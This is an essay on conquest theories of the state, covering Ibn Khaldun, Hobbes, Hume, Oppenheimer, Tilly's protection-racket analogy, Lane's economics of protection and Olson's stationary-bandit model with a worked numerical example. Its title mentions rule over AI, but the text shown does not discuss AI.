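# Conquest theories of the state: protection rackets, stationary bandits and who would come to rule over AI

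## What conquest theories of the state claim

Conquest theories of the state explain government as a product of organized force. An armed group subdues a population, or beats its rivals for control of one, and then lives off the people it rules. Courts, roads and public order follow because the rulers profit from them, or as a side effect of fighting. None of this requires anyone's agreement. The theories come from history, sociology and economics, and are usually opposed to the idea of a social contract.

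Writers in this tradition define a state as an organization that more or less successfully controls the main means of violence in a territory and taxes the people there. The sociologist Charles Tilly defined national states in much the same way, including the "more or less", in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). A government has a monopoly of violence when no lord, gang or militia in its territory can keep up an armed force against its will. Many European kings lacked this monopoly into the seventeenth century, because great nobles still had their own troops and castles. Taxation is a regular, compulsory payment to whoever controls the main means of violence. Because it is regular, people know roughly how much the collector will want and can plan to keep the rest, whereas a raider takes whatever is there on the day.

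Order is the standard example of a public good, something that benefits everyone in a territory whether or not they paid for it. If a patrol clears the bandits from a road, the road is as safe for travellers who didn't pay for the patrol as for those who did. So everyone would like somebody else to pay. A few families can often get round this by watching one another. But the economist Mancur Olson (1993) pointed out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that in a society of a million, each contributor bears the whole cost of a contribution and receives about a millionth of the gain.

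Contract theory holds that states arise from, or are best explained by, agreement among the people who will live under them. The name covers both a historical claim, that people once made such an agreement, and a method of moral argument based on what free and equal people would agree to. Conquest theories compete directly only with the historical claim.

### Three claims that come apart

Writers on conquest often treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence. The origin claim is that states began when one group conquered another. The war claim, which scholars call bellicist, is that preparing for and fighting wars against rivals built states up and determined which survived. The revenue claim is that rulers provide order because a peaceful, productive population yields them more revenue. This claim is part of predatory theory, the view that rulers build and run states to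 extract revenue for themselves.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose horsemen conquer a valley of farmers that desert cuts off from every possible rival. Only the origin claim is true of their state if they never fight again, their government stays the same size, and they keep the peace at a loss because their religion commands it.

Suppose instead that several towns vote freely to form a league, and a hostile neighbour then attacks them for fifty years. The league acquires a standing army, a treasury and a tax register. Its magistrates serve for one year without pay, keep order out of duty and gain nothing from a larger revenue. War made this state grow, but it did not begin in conquest, and its magistrates do not run its courts for profit.

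A hypothetical market town can illustrate the revenue claim alone. The town is at peace and invites a merchant to govern it, giving him command of the town guard and a tenth of the tolls for life. He polices the road and mends the bridge because he earns more when more traders pay tolls.

Real cases are usually mixtures, so evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, proving that war enlarged the French treasury in the seventeenth century does not explain how France first came to have kings.

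### From Ibn Khaldun to Oppenheimer

Ibn Khaldun's *The Muqaddimah* (1377) is an early and unusually full account of rule by conquest. Ibn Khaldun, a historian and statesman born in Tunis, built it around *asabiyyah*, which translators render as "group feeling", the solidarity that makes kin and close allies fight for one another. A chieftain's followers obey him, but he has no power to force them. Royal authority begins when he can rule by force, and Ibn Khaldun thought that any chieftain who saw a chance to gain this power would take it. A group that defeats another absorbs it and uses the added strength to seek more power, until it can match the reigning dynasty and replace it once that dynasty has grown weak. Where numbers and solidarity are about equal, the group more used to the hardships of desert life wins, because ease makes people less brave. He saw paying taxes as a sign of defeat,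 since he thought proud people would pay only when the alternative was destruction.

In *Excerpt from the Muqaddimah*, Ibn Khaldun argues that success then ruins the victors. Royal authority depends on soldiers and money, and a dynasty loses control of both. The ruler comes to fear the relatives who share his name and power, so he humiliates or kills them and relies on clients and hired troops, whose bond to him is weaker. Luxury meanwhile pushes spending past revenue, so he taxes market goods, then confiscates the fortunes of his tax collectors, and then those of his other wealthy subjects. Outlying provinces break away, and eventually a new group takes the centre. Ibn Khaldun thought a family's prestige lasted about four generations: the man who builds it, the son who learned from him in person, the grandson who follows tradition, and the great-grandson who assumes people defer to him because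 of his birth.

Most of Ibn Khaldun's account explains how one ruling group replaces another in a realm that already has a capital and a revenue worth taking. It explains the first states less well. He also thought that people in any society need someone to restrain them from fighting each other, so he did not reduce government to force. Abozeid, in *Re-reading Ibn-Khaldun in the 21st Century*, objects to modern interpreters, especially Abdullah Laroui and Nazih Ayubi, who fit him into frameworks from Hegel, Marx and Weber. The same objection applies to anyone who treats his dynasties, which were kin groups with followers, as early versions of the modern state.

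Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* appeared in 1651, is among the most famous contract theorists, but he also held that conquest could create a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes two ways he thought a commonwealth could form. People create one by institution when they covenant with one another to obey a common authority, and by acquisition when they promise to obey a conqueror who threatens them, in return for protection. Hobbes considered the two equally legitimate. In both cases people act out of fear, either of their neighbours or of the conqueror. Hobbes can therefore count as a contract what a historian would call a conquest, so evidence of invasions cannot refute a contract theory like his.

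David Hume took a narrower view of consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he accepted the contract theorists' account only for the remotest past. He reasoned that one man's natural force is no more than the strength of his limbs and the firmness of his courage, so nobody could have mastered a multitude of near-equals unless they went along with it. Early chieftains persuaded more than they commanded, and people fell into the habit of obeying because it was useful. But Hume wrote that almost all governments in recorded history began in "usurpation or conquest, or both".

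Hume also explained how so few could rule so many. A bold man at the head of an army or faction can rule a hundred times as many people as he has followers, provided he stops those people from assembling and learning his true strength. Even his own soldiers may wish him gone, but none of them acts because none knows what the others intend. Hume was also unimpressed by the favourite English example of government by consent, the Revolution of 1688, in which the majority of seven hundred men settled the succession for nearly ten million people. To the argument that people consent by staying in a country, he replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has nowhere to go. He compared the argument to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by leaping into the sea.

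In the nineteenth century the jurist and sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz based what he called the sociological concept of the state on the subjection of one people by another. Franz Oppenheimer credited him as the pathfinder in *The State* (1908) and added an economic argument. Oppenheimer's central contrast is between the economic means of getting wealth, which is one's own labour and its fair exchange for the labour of others, and the political means, which is taking what others have made and giving nothing back. He calls the state "an organization of the political means", so it can appear only where people have already produced something to take. In his account, hunters store little and have no use for slaves, and farmers with land to spare gain nothing by raiding other farmers. Herdsmen can put captives to work, move fast and fight with discipline, so the typical founders of a state are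 a herding people who overrun a farming one.

Oppenheimer divided the passage from raid to government into six stages and thought the step into the second mattered most. At first the herdsmen kill, burn and carry off what they can. In time they notice that a murdered peasant cannot plough and a felled fruit tree bears nothing, so they begin to take only the surplus and leave the peasant his house, his tools and enough food to last until the next crop. Oppenheimer likened the early raider to a bear that wrecks a hive for its honey, and the later one to a bee-keeper who leaves the bees enough for the winter. Herdsmen who live off the surplus also have a reason to drive away other raiders, and the peasants start to call on them for protection. By the third stage the peasants bring the surplus to the herdsmen's tents themselves, which avoids the violence of a raid and saves the herdsmen the trouble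 of collecting it. Oppenheimer was thus making the revenue claim some eighty years before Olson gave it an economic model.

### The missing conquerors

Oppenheimer thought he could prove that conquest was the only possible origin of a state. He rejected the account in which free and equal farmers slowly become rich or poor according to how thrifty or careless they are. Its supporters, he noted, agreed that no one would work for a landlord while free land remained. Germany had 34 million hectares of farmland and 17 million people in farming households, which he calculated as ten hectares for each family of five, when seven and a half would keep a family comfortably. Land had not run out even in Germany, yet a landless class had existed for centuries, so he concluded that somebody must have closed the land off by force.

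Oppenheimer called this proof mathematical, but it is not. The division leaves out every German who did not live by farming. And even if the land had not run out, foreigners need not have seized it. A priesthood or a local chief with armed followers could have closed it off. Oppenheimer himself described herding peoples among whom luck, skilful breeding and priestly office made some people rich and others poor without war, although he believed that misfortune and division among heirs soon evened out their wealth again.

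The weakness matters because the standard objection to Oppenheimer's theory is that many early states show no sign of foreign conquerors. In his lifetime, Rudolf Holsti and other ethnologists raised a related objection by collecting cases of peoples with government and leaders but no classes. In a 1922 preface, Oppenheimer accepted their facts but did not count these cases as states. He replied that any human group has some authority that settles disputes, but he reserved the word "state" for the domination of one class over others, which he said could come about only when one ethnic group subjected another. This reply accounts for leaders in classless societies but not for a class society that grew up from within. Against that possibility he had only the land calculation. He admitted that without this deduction the verdict would have to be "not proven", since the beginnings of human history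 are unknown.

Later authors kept the mechanism but no longer required the conquerors to be foreign, because it doesn't depend on ancestry. It needs some people who can organize more force than their neighbours and a population that produces enough to support them. Tilly wrote about European kings who disarmed their own nobles, Olson started from warlords in China, and the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that neighbouring villages at war over scarce farmland could produce a state without an outside invader. This version of the theory is much easier to defend but probably harder to test, since almost any early ruler had rivals to put down.

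### Origins and legitimacy

Conquest theories make a causal claim about how states came about. Such a theory could be right in every detail without settling whether the people under a state have a moral duty to obey it.

Hume most clearly separated how governments began from whether people should obey them. He traced nearly every government to force, but argued that people should generally obey their governments anyway, because society cannot survive without magistrates and magistrates are useless if nobody heeds them. He thought a promise to obey would add nothing, since the reason to keep promises is also that society could not manage otherwise. He observed that land titles are in the same position, because the ownership of any field traces back to fraud or injustice at some point. Hobbes reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He held that a government's claim to obedience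 depends on whether it protects its subjects, so a conqueror who protects them has that claim, and a government they founded by agreement loses it when it can no longer protect them.

Habit helps to explain why people obey their rulers, but it doesn't give them a reason to. Hume noticed that when a family has ruled for a long time, people who once saw it as foreign conquerors come to regard it as their native princes. Ibn Khaldun wrote of old dynasties whose subjects could no longer imagine disobedience.

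History bears on legitimacy once someone adds a moral premise. If only actual consent can create a duty to obey, as the contract theorists Hume was answering believed, then finding that almost nobody ever consented seriously weakens the state's claim to obedience. Oppenheimer thought the tale of thrifty founders existed to justify the privileges of the upper classes, and that a true history of conquest would remove that justification. It would, but it would not weaken a defense of the same institutions based, like Hume's, on their present usefulness.

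## The state as a protection racket

If the state is defended by its usefulness, then it matters what people get for their taxes and what would happen to them if they stopped paying. Tilly began his 1985 essay by distinguishing a racketeer, who creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it, from a legitimate protector, who provides needed protection against a danger he has little control over. The protector's claim to legitimacy is stronger if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly added that the best offer comes from someone who reliably and cheaply keeps off both local racketeers and outside marauders.

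A government runs a racket, on this test, to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own actions. Tilly thought many governments did so, since they often invent or provoke threats of war, and their own repression and taxation are often the largest danger to their citizens' livelihoods. The same ruler can provide real protection against one danger and run a racket with another. Suppose a king's ships protect coastal fishermen from pirates, but he also picks a quarrel with a neighbour, whose troops then burn the border villages. The king is a protector to the fishermen but closer to a racketeer to the villagers. Criminals can also provide real protection. Tilly remarked that a mobster may really be a brothel's best guarantee against the police.

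The price part of the test is harder to apply, because a government with a monopoly of violence has no competitors in its own territory whose prices could be compared with its taxes. An observer can still compare those taxes with the cost of producing protection, or with what people pay under other governments. Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice, had made both comparisons.

### Lane's economics of protection

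Lane treated governments as enterprises that produce protection and sell it whether or not people want it. He thought that competition, which usually lowers prices, made protection more expensive because armed groups competing for the same territory have to spend more on fighting each other. He also thought that violence was cheaper to produce on a large scale. Both points favour monopoly, though the size of the monopoly changes with weapons and transport. In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, Lane (1958) judged that governing more than one province was a disadvantage in much of medieval Europe. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly hold even one province unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom.

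Tilly illustrated the model with a prince who can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the other 25 million tribute, meaning what a ruler collects beyond the cost of providing protection. A merchant among the prince's subjects pays 10 pounds of those taxes and gets safe access to world markets. His foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access. Lane called the merchant's 5-pound gain a protection rent, using "rent" to mean income from an advantage that competitors lack.

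The prince overcharges the merchant but still leaves him better off than his rivals. If tribute makes up a third of everyone's taxes, about 3.33 of the merchant's 10 pounds are tribute. If the prince cut taxes to cover only his costs, the merchant would pay about 6.67 pounds and his protection rent would rise to 8.33. If the prince instead raised taxes by half, and nobody evaded them, he would collect 112.5 million and his tribute would rise to 62.5 million. The merchant would then pay 15 pounds, like his competitors, and his protection rent would disappear.

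A ruler can also create protection rents by making life more dangerous for foreigners, and Lane allowed for governments that attacked their merchants' competitors. Tilly described the same arrangement on the docks, where a shipowner pays tribute to a union boss to prevent trouble among the longshoremen. The shipowner then avoids the strikes that hold up other firms.

How a government uses these opportunities depends on who owns it. Lane considered three kinds of owner, and Tilly added a dominant class.

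| Owner of the government | Costs of protection | Tribute | Protection rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens in general | As low as possible | As low as possible | As high as possible |
| A self-interested monarch | Whatever level brings the most tribute | As high as possible | Indifferent |
| The managers themselves | High, since their own wages are a cost | As high as possible on top of those costs | Indifferent |
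| A dominant class | Not specified | As high as possible, for the benefit of the class | Adjusted to suit the class's business |

Tilly compared the first three to a Jeffersonian democracy, a petty despotism and a military junta. A taxpayer might not notice much difference between the despot and the junta. The monarch who collects 75 million and spends 50 million keeps 25 million as tribute. If army officers took over and raised their own pay until costs reached 70 million, tribute would fall to 5 million while taxes stayed the same. Tribute is therefore a poor measure of exploitation under military rule.

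Tilly added the dominant class because scholars disagreed about whether governments act independently of the richest people in a society. If the dominant class controls the government, tribute should go to its members, and protection rents should follow their economic interests. An independent government should grow larger and pay its managers well, without favoring particular merchants or landlords. Tilly proposed this test for particular cases but did not apply it to any.

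He also thought Lane had been too kind to governments in treating every taxpayer as a customer. Lane had already answered this objection by arguing that force is a matter of degree, since people who depend on a single supplier of water must also pay or die, and so must many people buying food in a famine. Taxpayers also often had some way out, he added. In Ptolemaic and Roman Egypt they fled into the desert. Serfs ran away to towns, where they could hide for a year and a day. Smuggling meant that a king could charge a higher salt tax in the middle of his kingdom than on its frontiers.

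These escape routes limited what a ruler could charge. But a taxpayer who refuses to pay is in danger from the tax collector himself, whereas the water seller did not make his customers thirsty. Lane's terms obscure this difference. He tended to count everything a ruler took by force as payment for protection, as long as the people paying could keep up both their payments and their production. He used the word "plunder" only for what went beyond that.

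Tilly also complained that Lane did not separate the cost of armed force in general from the cost of using it to protect taxpayers. Suppose the prince spends 20 million of his 50 million pounds on a campaign to win a foreign throne. By Lane's definition, the tribute is still 25 million, although the subjects are paying 45 million more than it costs to protect them.

### How war left tax offices behind

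To deal with this problem, Tilly separated four activities that Lane had grouped together. War making is eliminating or neutralizing a ruler's rivals outside the territory he controls. State making, in Tilly's narrow sense, is doing the same to his rivals inside it. Protection is eliminating or neutralizing the enemies of the ruler's clients. In early modern Europe, these clients were typically landlords, churchmen and the monarch's armed retainers. Extraction is acquiring the means for the other three activities, by anything from plunder to bureaucratic taxation.

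Only protection matches what the customers in Lane's account were buying. The other activities may increase or reduce it. A war against foreign traders protects merchants at home, but in a society of hostile classes, a ruler who favours one class and crushes his internal rivals leaves some of the other classes less safe.

Tilly described how the activities fed one another in what he called an idealized sequence. A great lord fights well enough to dominate a large territory. He needs men, arms, food and money for further war, so he takes them from the people who live there. Armed local magnates obstruct him and may side with his enemies, so he has to buy them off or subdue them. The Tudors disbanded the private armies of the English lords and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII destroyed the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s on the advice of his minister Richelieu, though nobles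 raised armies against the crown again in mid-century. To collect from people whom the magnates used to control, the ruler needs tax officials, account keepers, courts and police, which remain after the war and make it easier to pay for the next one.

Kings also borrowed. In 1522, after he lost Milan, Francis I of France raised 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to continue his war against the emperor Charles V. By the death of Louis XIV in 1715, the crown's debt had reached about 3 billion francs, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Rulers who depended on credit came to have a lasting interest in keeping bankers rich and trade busy. Taxes seldom went back to their old level after a war, and in Britain they rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

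Tilly argued that the people who built national states neither intended to create them nor, as a rule, foresaw them. They wanted to beat their rivals. Generally, the more an activity cost, the more organization it left behind. The rulers of Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of larger neighbours despite having a small population, and ended up with an enormous bureaucracy. England had more trade to tax, and customs and excise were cheaper to collect than taxes on land, so its kings managed with a relatively small fiscal staff.

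The sequence fits some countries much better than others. Tilly came to think that he and his co-authors had been wrong to assume, in a 1975 volume, that European states followed one main path, that of Britain, France and Brandenburg-Prussia. *Charles Tilly's Historical Sociology* (Van der Linden, 2009) describes the three paths with which Tilly replaced it in 1990. Rulers in Poland and Russia relied heavily on coercion because they had little capital to draw on. The Dutch had plenty of capital and used less coercion, and France and Britain combined the two about equally.

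### Rulers who needed their subjects

Tilly argued that European rulers came to be limited because people resisted their tax collectors and recruiters. In his account, authorities who met strong popular resistance conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies in exchange for money and soldiers, and these concessions then restricted how they could make war and collect taxes. Resistance achieved most when part of the ruling class joined in. The gentry who mobilized against Charles I changed English institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion had.

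A ruler who can get arms elsewhere does not have to bargain with taxpayers for them. Tilly thought this had happened in many countries that became independent in the twentieth century. Their armies got equipment and training from a foreign power, often the United States or the Soviet Union, in return for commodities or an alliance. If the foreign power also guaranteed the country's borders, the army could use its strength at home. It was more powerful than any other organization in the country, which gave its commanders a strong incentive to seize the government.

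El Salvador is an example of a state whose clients and victims lived in the same country. Stanley (1996) describes its military government as a protection racket in which the army shielded the elites from popular uprising in return for a concession to govern. This protection included mass murder by the security forces, who killed 25,000 peasants and workers in 1932, and the government killed another 50,000 civilians between 1978 and 1991. Stanley blames the United States for strengthening this army, but Cold War patronage can't explain the 1932 massacre. Whether the army was also a racketeer by Tilly's test depends on how far its own killings provoked the uprising that the elites feared.

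Foreign arms did not always make a ruler secure. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) examined every autocratic client regime from 1946 to 2010 and found that sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France was not associated with survival, while Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Casey argues that the Soviet Union imposed effective measures against coups on its clients, while the Western powers left their clients exposed to coups by their own officers. This fits Tilly's warning about overgrown armies. Casey's study doesn't test whether client rulers conceded less to their subjects, because a regime can survive with or without concessions.

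Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, challenges the European half of Tilly's contrast more directly, arguing that England acquired a parliament because its kings were strong. They ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full powers to bind the people at home, so that nobody could later refuse to pay what the representatives had agreed to. The communities bore the expense, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. On this account, representation was an obligation to the king long before it was a right. Magna Carta, the usual example of a weak king giving way, came after King John had squeezed his barons for almost two decades. Only two of its sixty-three articles dealt with taxation, and later reissues omitted both. By 1400 Parliament had asked kings to reconfirm the charter forty times in response to tax demands,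 which Boucoyannis takes as a sign that kings were selling promises they did not keep.

Boucoyannis, in *Medieval Institutions*, proposes that Parliament became a regular institution because it dispensed justice, rather than because kings needed war taxes. Kings needed extraordinary taxes only occasionally, but their subjects always had disputes to settle, and Parliament was also a high court. At most a third of the meetings of the English Parliament and the French Estates-General before 1350 concerned taxes.

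*Window of Opportunity* (2023), by Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, gives Tilly's bargaining claim more support. It studies forty-four medieval European monarchies and finds that a polity averaging one conflict a year over a quarter of a century was 5.6 percentage points more likely to gain a parliament in any given year than one that never fought. But war had this effect only after rulers had allowed self-governing towns to form. These towns collected taxes, and kings had too few officials to catch them if they delayed. Chinese emperors also fought wars, but they had bureaucracies to collect their taxes and so had no such reason to invite merchants into their councils. War therefore gave subjects a voice only when the ruler needed their cooperation to collect taxes, which makes the bargaining claim more precise.

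The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they date the start of parliaments differently. Cox and colleagues count from when townsmen joined a council that already controlled taxation, which in England was 1265. Boucoyannis starts in 1216, with meetings of the king and his nobles, and accepts that bargaining may have mattered to the later growth of these institutions. The need to fund wars may well explain why kings called in the towns without explaining why the nobles were already there. Tilly's claim is therefore more convincing about how assemblies grew than about how they began.

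Tilly's contrast with client states may survive the criticism. Boucoyannis holds that powerful people support an assembly when the government can effectively tax them, because they can use it to influence what they pay. A ruler who lives on foreign aid has less need to tax the powerful, so they have less reason to want an assembly. This leads to much the same prediction as Tilly's, but the explanation is that client states lack a ruler strong enough to tax the rich.

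### How well the analogy fits

Tilly admitted that his essay contained "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He offered it as a way of putting ideas in order and confined it to a few centuries of European history. Scholars have since tested statistically whether war built states, but these tests do not settle whether states were rackets. To settle that, someone would have to identify the dangers that a particular government's subjects faced and work out how many the government had caused. Tilly asserted that the share was often large, but he did not measure it.

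The analogy also leaves out much of what modern governments do. Van der Linden objects that defining states by their use of coercion suits the early modern period better than later ones, when governments also employed schoolteachers, social workers and refuse collectors. Tilly had partly allowed for this, writing that some people may reasonably accept a government's monopoly of violence in return for its other services. Providing good services would not stop a government from being a racketeer, but it would give people a reason to keep it.

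A more common objection is that governments have legitimacy and gangsters don't. Tilly answered it with the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. On this definition, the consent of the governed usually counts for less than the support of other power holders. Tilly added that other authorities are more likely to back whoever controls substantial force, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they want stable surroundings. If so, a government's legitimacy comes largely from its armed strength and can't be what separates the government from a gang.

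This explains some things well, such as the settlements that ended Europe's large wars. From 1648 at the latest, the surviving states bargained over who should rule the defeated territories and where the borders should run, without consulting the inhabitants. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because most people who call a government legitimate mean that its subjects accept it or ought to, and Stinchcombe's definition leaves that meaning out. Tilly himself relied on the ordinary meaning when he included wider assent among subjects in his list of what eventually distinguished the violence of states from that of other organizations. If that assent makes people pay and obey with less coercion, it changes how a government works, even if it began in fear or habit.

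A bigger problem with the word "racket" is that many of the enemies were real. By Tilly's test, a ruler who guards his subjects against an invader he did not provoke is a legitimate protector. Early modern Europe had plenty of invaders, but most were other rulers who offered their own subjects the same protection. If two gangs on neighbouring streets each charge their shopkeepers for protection against the other, neither controls the danger it guards against, so each can pass the test. Yet the shopkeepers on both streets would be safer if both gangs disappeared. Europe's kings were often in this position. Together they created much of the danger that each protected his subjects from, and a king who disarmed alone would only have exposed his subjects to the others. Tilly observed that before the twentieth century any state that neglected war was likely to disappear.

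## Roving bandits, stationary bandits and the encompassing interest

Tilly's kings taxed their subjects to fight one another. Olson left out the rival kings and asked what a single ruler would do with a territory he held securely. His 1993 article begins with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy the best form of government because the king owns the country and fixes its problems as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. Olson was a convinced democrat, but he accepted that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive. He set out to explain how strong that reason is and how much such a ruler would tax.

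Olson's argument starts with how theft reduces production. A family that expects thieves to take its harvest stops planting more than it can eat or hide. Where anyone can steal, people produce little, which leaves little for thieves to take. Everybody could therefore gain from a peaceful order, but Olson thought that only small groups would establish one by agreement.

Suppose a band of ten families lives by a river. A night on watch takes a family one day's work but saves the band twenty days' worth of food. Each family's share of the saving is two days, so a family gains by keeping watch even if nobody else does. In a small band, each family can also tell the others that it will help only if they do. Olson noted that the simplest hunting and gathering bands have about 50 to 100 members, including children, and that anthropologists find they normally keep the peace by voluntary agreement.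 Many have no chief, and a band that disagrees too strongly can split. Like Oppenheimer, he thought such peoples had little reason to conquer each other.

Farming made much larger populations possible, but in a society of a million people, someone who helps to keep order receives only about a millionth of the gain and so has little reason to help. Olson wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its individual members. He accepted that small tribes could sometimes form federations, and that some of the earliest farming societies may have been such federations. But he thought that voluntary action would fail again once there were very many small groups.

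Several economists have objected to Olson's premise that each person in a society of a million gets only about a millionth of the gain from order. Order is a public good, so a contributor's own benefit need not shrink as the population grows. Each person may still contribute less in a larger group, because he can rely on others, but the group's total effort need not fall. This objection weakens Olson's premise without removing it. Someone who ignores the benefit to a million neighbours will still contribute far less than they would all like him to, and in so large a group, his threat to stop helping unless they help has no effect.

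### The warlord and the White Wolf

Most large societies have avoided anarchy. Olson found an explanation for this by chance, while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. These men conquered territory with armed bands, made themselves lords of it, taxed the people heavily and kept much of the money. Feng was known for fighting bandits and for defeating the large roving army of one called White Wolf. Olson wrote that most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. He wondered why they would prefer a warlord who stole from them continually to bandits who soon moved on.

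In Olson's account, a roving bandit, who robs people by force and moves on, has no reason to leave his victims anything, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit monopolizes theft in one territory and steals through regular taxation. If he leaves people part of their crop, they have a reason to plant again, and he can tax the next harvest too. He forbids others to murder or maim his subjects because each of them is a source of revenue. He also pays for roads or courts when they raise taxable income enough to repay him. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", borrowing Adam Smith's image of self-interest that unintentionally serves other people.

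Oppenheimer had already described herdsmen learning to spare peasants and their fruit trees. Olson added an explanation of why the peasants had not established order themselves before the herdsmen came, and a rule for how much order a ruler will pay for.

The Chinese story is better as an illustration than as evidence. White Wolf, or Bai Lang, began his rebellion in 1913 and was beaten by the end of 1914. Feng was then still an officer in the national government's army and had no territory of his own to tax, so the campaign cannot show a stationary bandit defending his revenue. The China Project's *White Wolf* quotes a folk song that praises White Wolf for robbing the rich and helping the poor, although his enemies called him a common pest. Whether a villager preferred him to a warlord probably depended on how much the villager owned.

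The theory explains why a bandit who can hold a territory would want to settle there, but not how he gets enough men to hold it. Each member of his gang would rather someone else did the dangerous fighting. Loot helps solve this problem because the leader can pay the men who fight and give nothing to those who stay behind. Villagers who organize a patrol can't withhold safety in the same way, since a man who skips his turn still walks on a safe road. This gives armed robbers an advantage over people who cooperate peacefully, even when the robbers are far outnumbered.

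Olson's theory is predatory, but he thought the phrase "predatory state" was misleading. A wolf does nothing for the elk it preys on, so he compared the ruler to a rancher, who makes sure that his cattle have water and protection. He was just as critical of the villager's comparison with a house owner, because an autocrat is more like the owner of everything in the country, including the people's capacity to work, and charges a monopoly price for all of it. Olson thought that palaces, and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes, did less harm to societies than their rulers' desire for armies, prestige and more territory.

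### The reciprocal rule

A stationary bandit looks after his territory because he has what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total income large enough to make its holder care whether that income grows. The larger his stake, the more he will spend on the territory. A ruler who takes a third of all income gets a third of whatever a new road adds, so he will keep spending on roads until his last dollar raises national income by only three dollars, which just repays him. If he took half, he would stop when his last dollar added two. In general, he stops when the last dollar he spends raises society's income by the reciprocal of his share.

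McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Let t be the tax rate, G the amount spent on public goods, and Y(t, G) the national income that results. Taxes lower income because they discourage work and trade, and public goods raise it. The autocrat chooses t and G to make his surplus as large as possible:

tY(t, G) − G

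For any given level of public goods, G, the stationary bandit sets the tax rate, t, that maximizes his revenue. A further increase would shrink income too much to raise more tax. He then spends on public goods until one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of tax. Since he collects only the fraction t of any extra income, that unit must add 1/t to national income, which is the reciprocal rule.

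The authors assumed that a given tax rate destroys the same percentage of income however many public goods there are. This makes the two decisions separable, so the autocrat's best tax rate is the same whether he builds one road or a hundred. They also assumed that he expects to rule indefinitely. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has much less reason to invest.

The model also leaves out the cost of holding power, which was central for Lane and Tilly. In the model, the autocrat pays for roads and courts but not for the soldiers who keep him on the throne. If those soldiers cost a fixed sum, he would choose the same tax rate and public goods and keep less. If they cost more than his surplus, he would do better to go back to roving.

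Olson believed that real autocrats had pushed taxes as far as the model implies, citing the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the Roman Empire in its later period. These rulers may have collected all they could and still taxed below the revenue-maximizing rate. A king may be unable to collect more because his subjects resist, or because he has too few officials to catch evaders, even though higher taxes would bring in more revenue if he could enforce them. Evidence that a king was always short of money therefore does not show that he had reached the revenue-maximizing rate.

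### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real economy. Suppose that national income is

Y = 80(1 − t)√G

The square root means that each additional unit of public goods adds less to production than the one before. The factor (1 − t) means that a 50 percent tax halves what people produce. Without public goods, they produce nothing.

Under roving bandits, nobody provides public goods, so G = 0 and Y = 0. This is harsher than real anarchy, where people still grow and hide some food.

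A stationary bandit collects tY = 80t(1 − t)√G. This is largest when t = 1/2, so he takes half of all income and his revenue is 20√G. His surplus after paying for public goods is 20√G − G, which is largest when G = 100. National income is then 400. He collects 200 in tax and nets 100, and his subjects keep 200. One more unit of public goods would add 2 to national income and 1 to his revenue, which would just cover its cost.

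Now suppose that the people govern themselves unanimously and tax only to pay for public goods. Tax revenue must equal spending on public goods, so tY = G and √G = 80t(1 − t). Their after-tax income is (1 − t)Y, or 6,400t(1 − t)³, and they choose the tax rate that maximizes it, t = 1/4. National income is then 900, of which they spend 225 on public goods and keep 675.

| Who governs | Tax rate | Public goods | National income | Rulers' surplus | Earners keep after tax |
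|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two autocrats taxing the same people | 1/3 each | 20 | 119 | 59 (both together) | 40 |
| One autocrat | 1/2 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| A group earning a fifth of market income | 3/8 | 156 | 625 | 78 | 391 |
| A group earning a third or more | 1/4 | 225 | 900 | 0 | 675 |
| Everyone | 1/4 | 225 | 900 | 0 | 675 |

The subjects gain 200 when one autocrat replaces roving bandits, and they would gain another 475 if self-government replaced the autocrat. So the bandit who settles improves their lives a great deal but leaves most of the possible gain unrealized. They lose far more by having him as ruler, 475, than the 100 he nets. If they could pay him a flat 150 a year to govern as they would govern themselves, both sides would be much better off. But thousands of people would have to act together to make that offer, which they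 could not do in the first place, and the ruler would have to keep his promise after he had been paid.

A government of everyone provides more public goods than the autocrat mainly because its taxes are lower. In this example both stop spending when the last unit adds 2 to national income, but for different reasons. The government of everyone stops there because raising each unit of revenue also reduces production. People work more at a tax rate of a quarter than at a half, which makes roads and courts more useful, so more of them are worth building.

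The row with two autocrats shows why the monopoly matters. Each sets the tax rate that is best for himself, taking the other's rate as given, and ignores the damage his tax does to the other's revenue. Together they take two-thirds of a much smaller income and net 59, compared with 100 for a single ruler. Their subjects keep a fifth of what they would keep under one ruler. A similar loss occurs when tax collectors take money for themselves. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, considers collectors who double every tax and keep the difference. In his example, the autocrat responds by halving the official rate, but his subjects end up with half as much as before and his own surplus falls by three-quarters.

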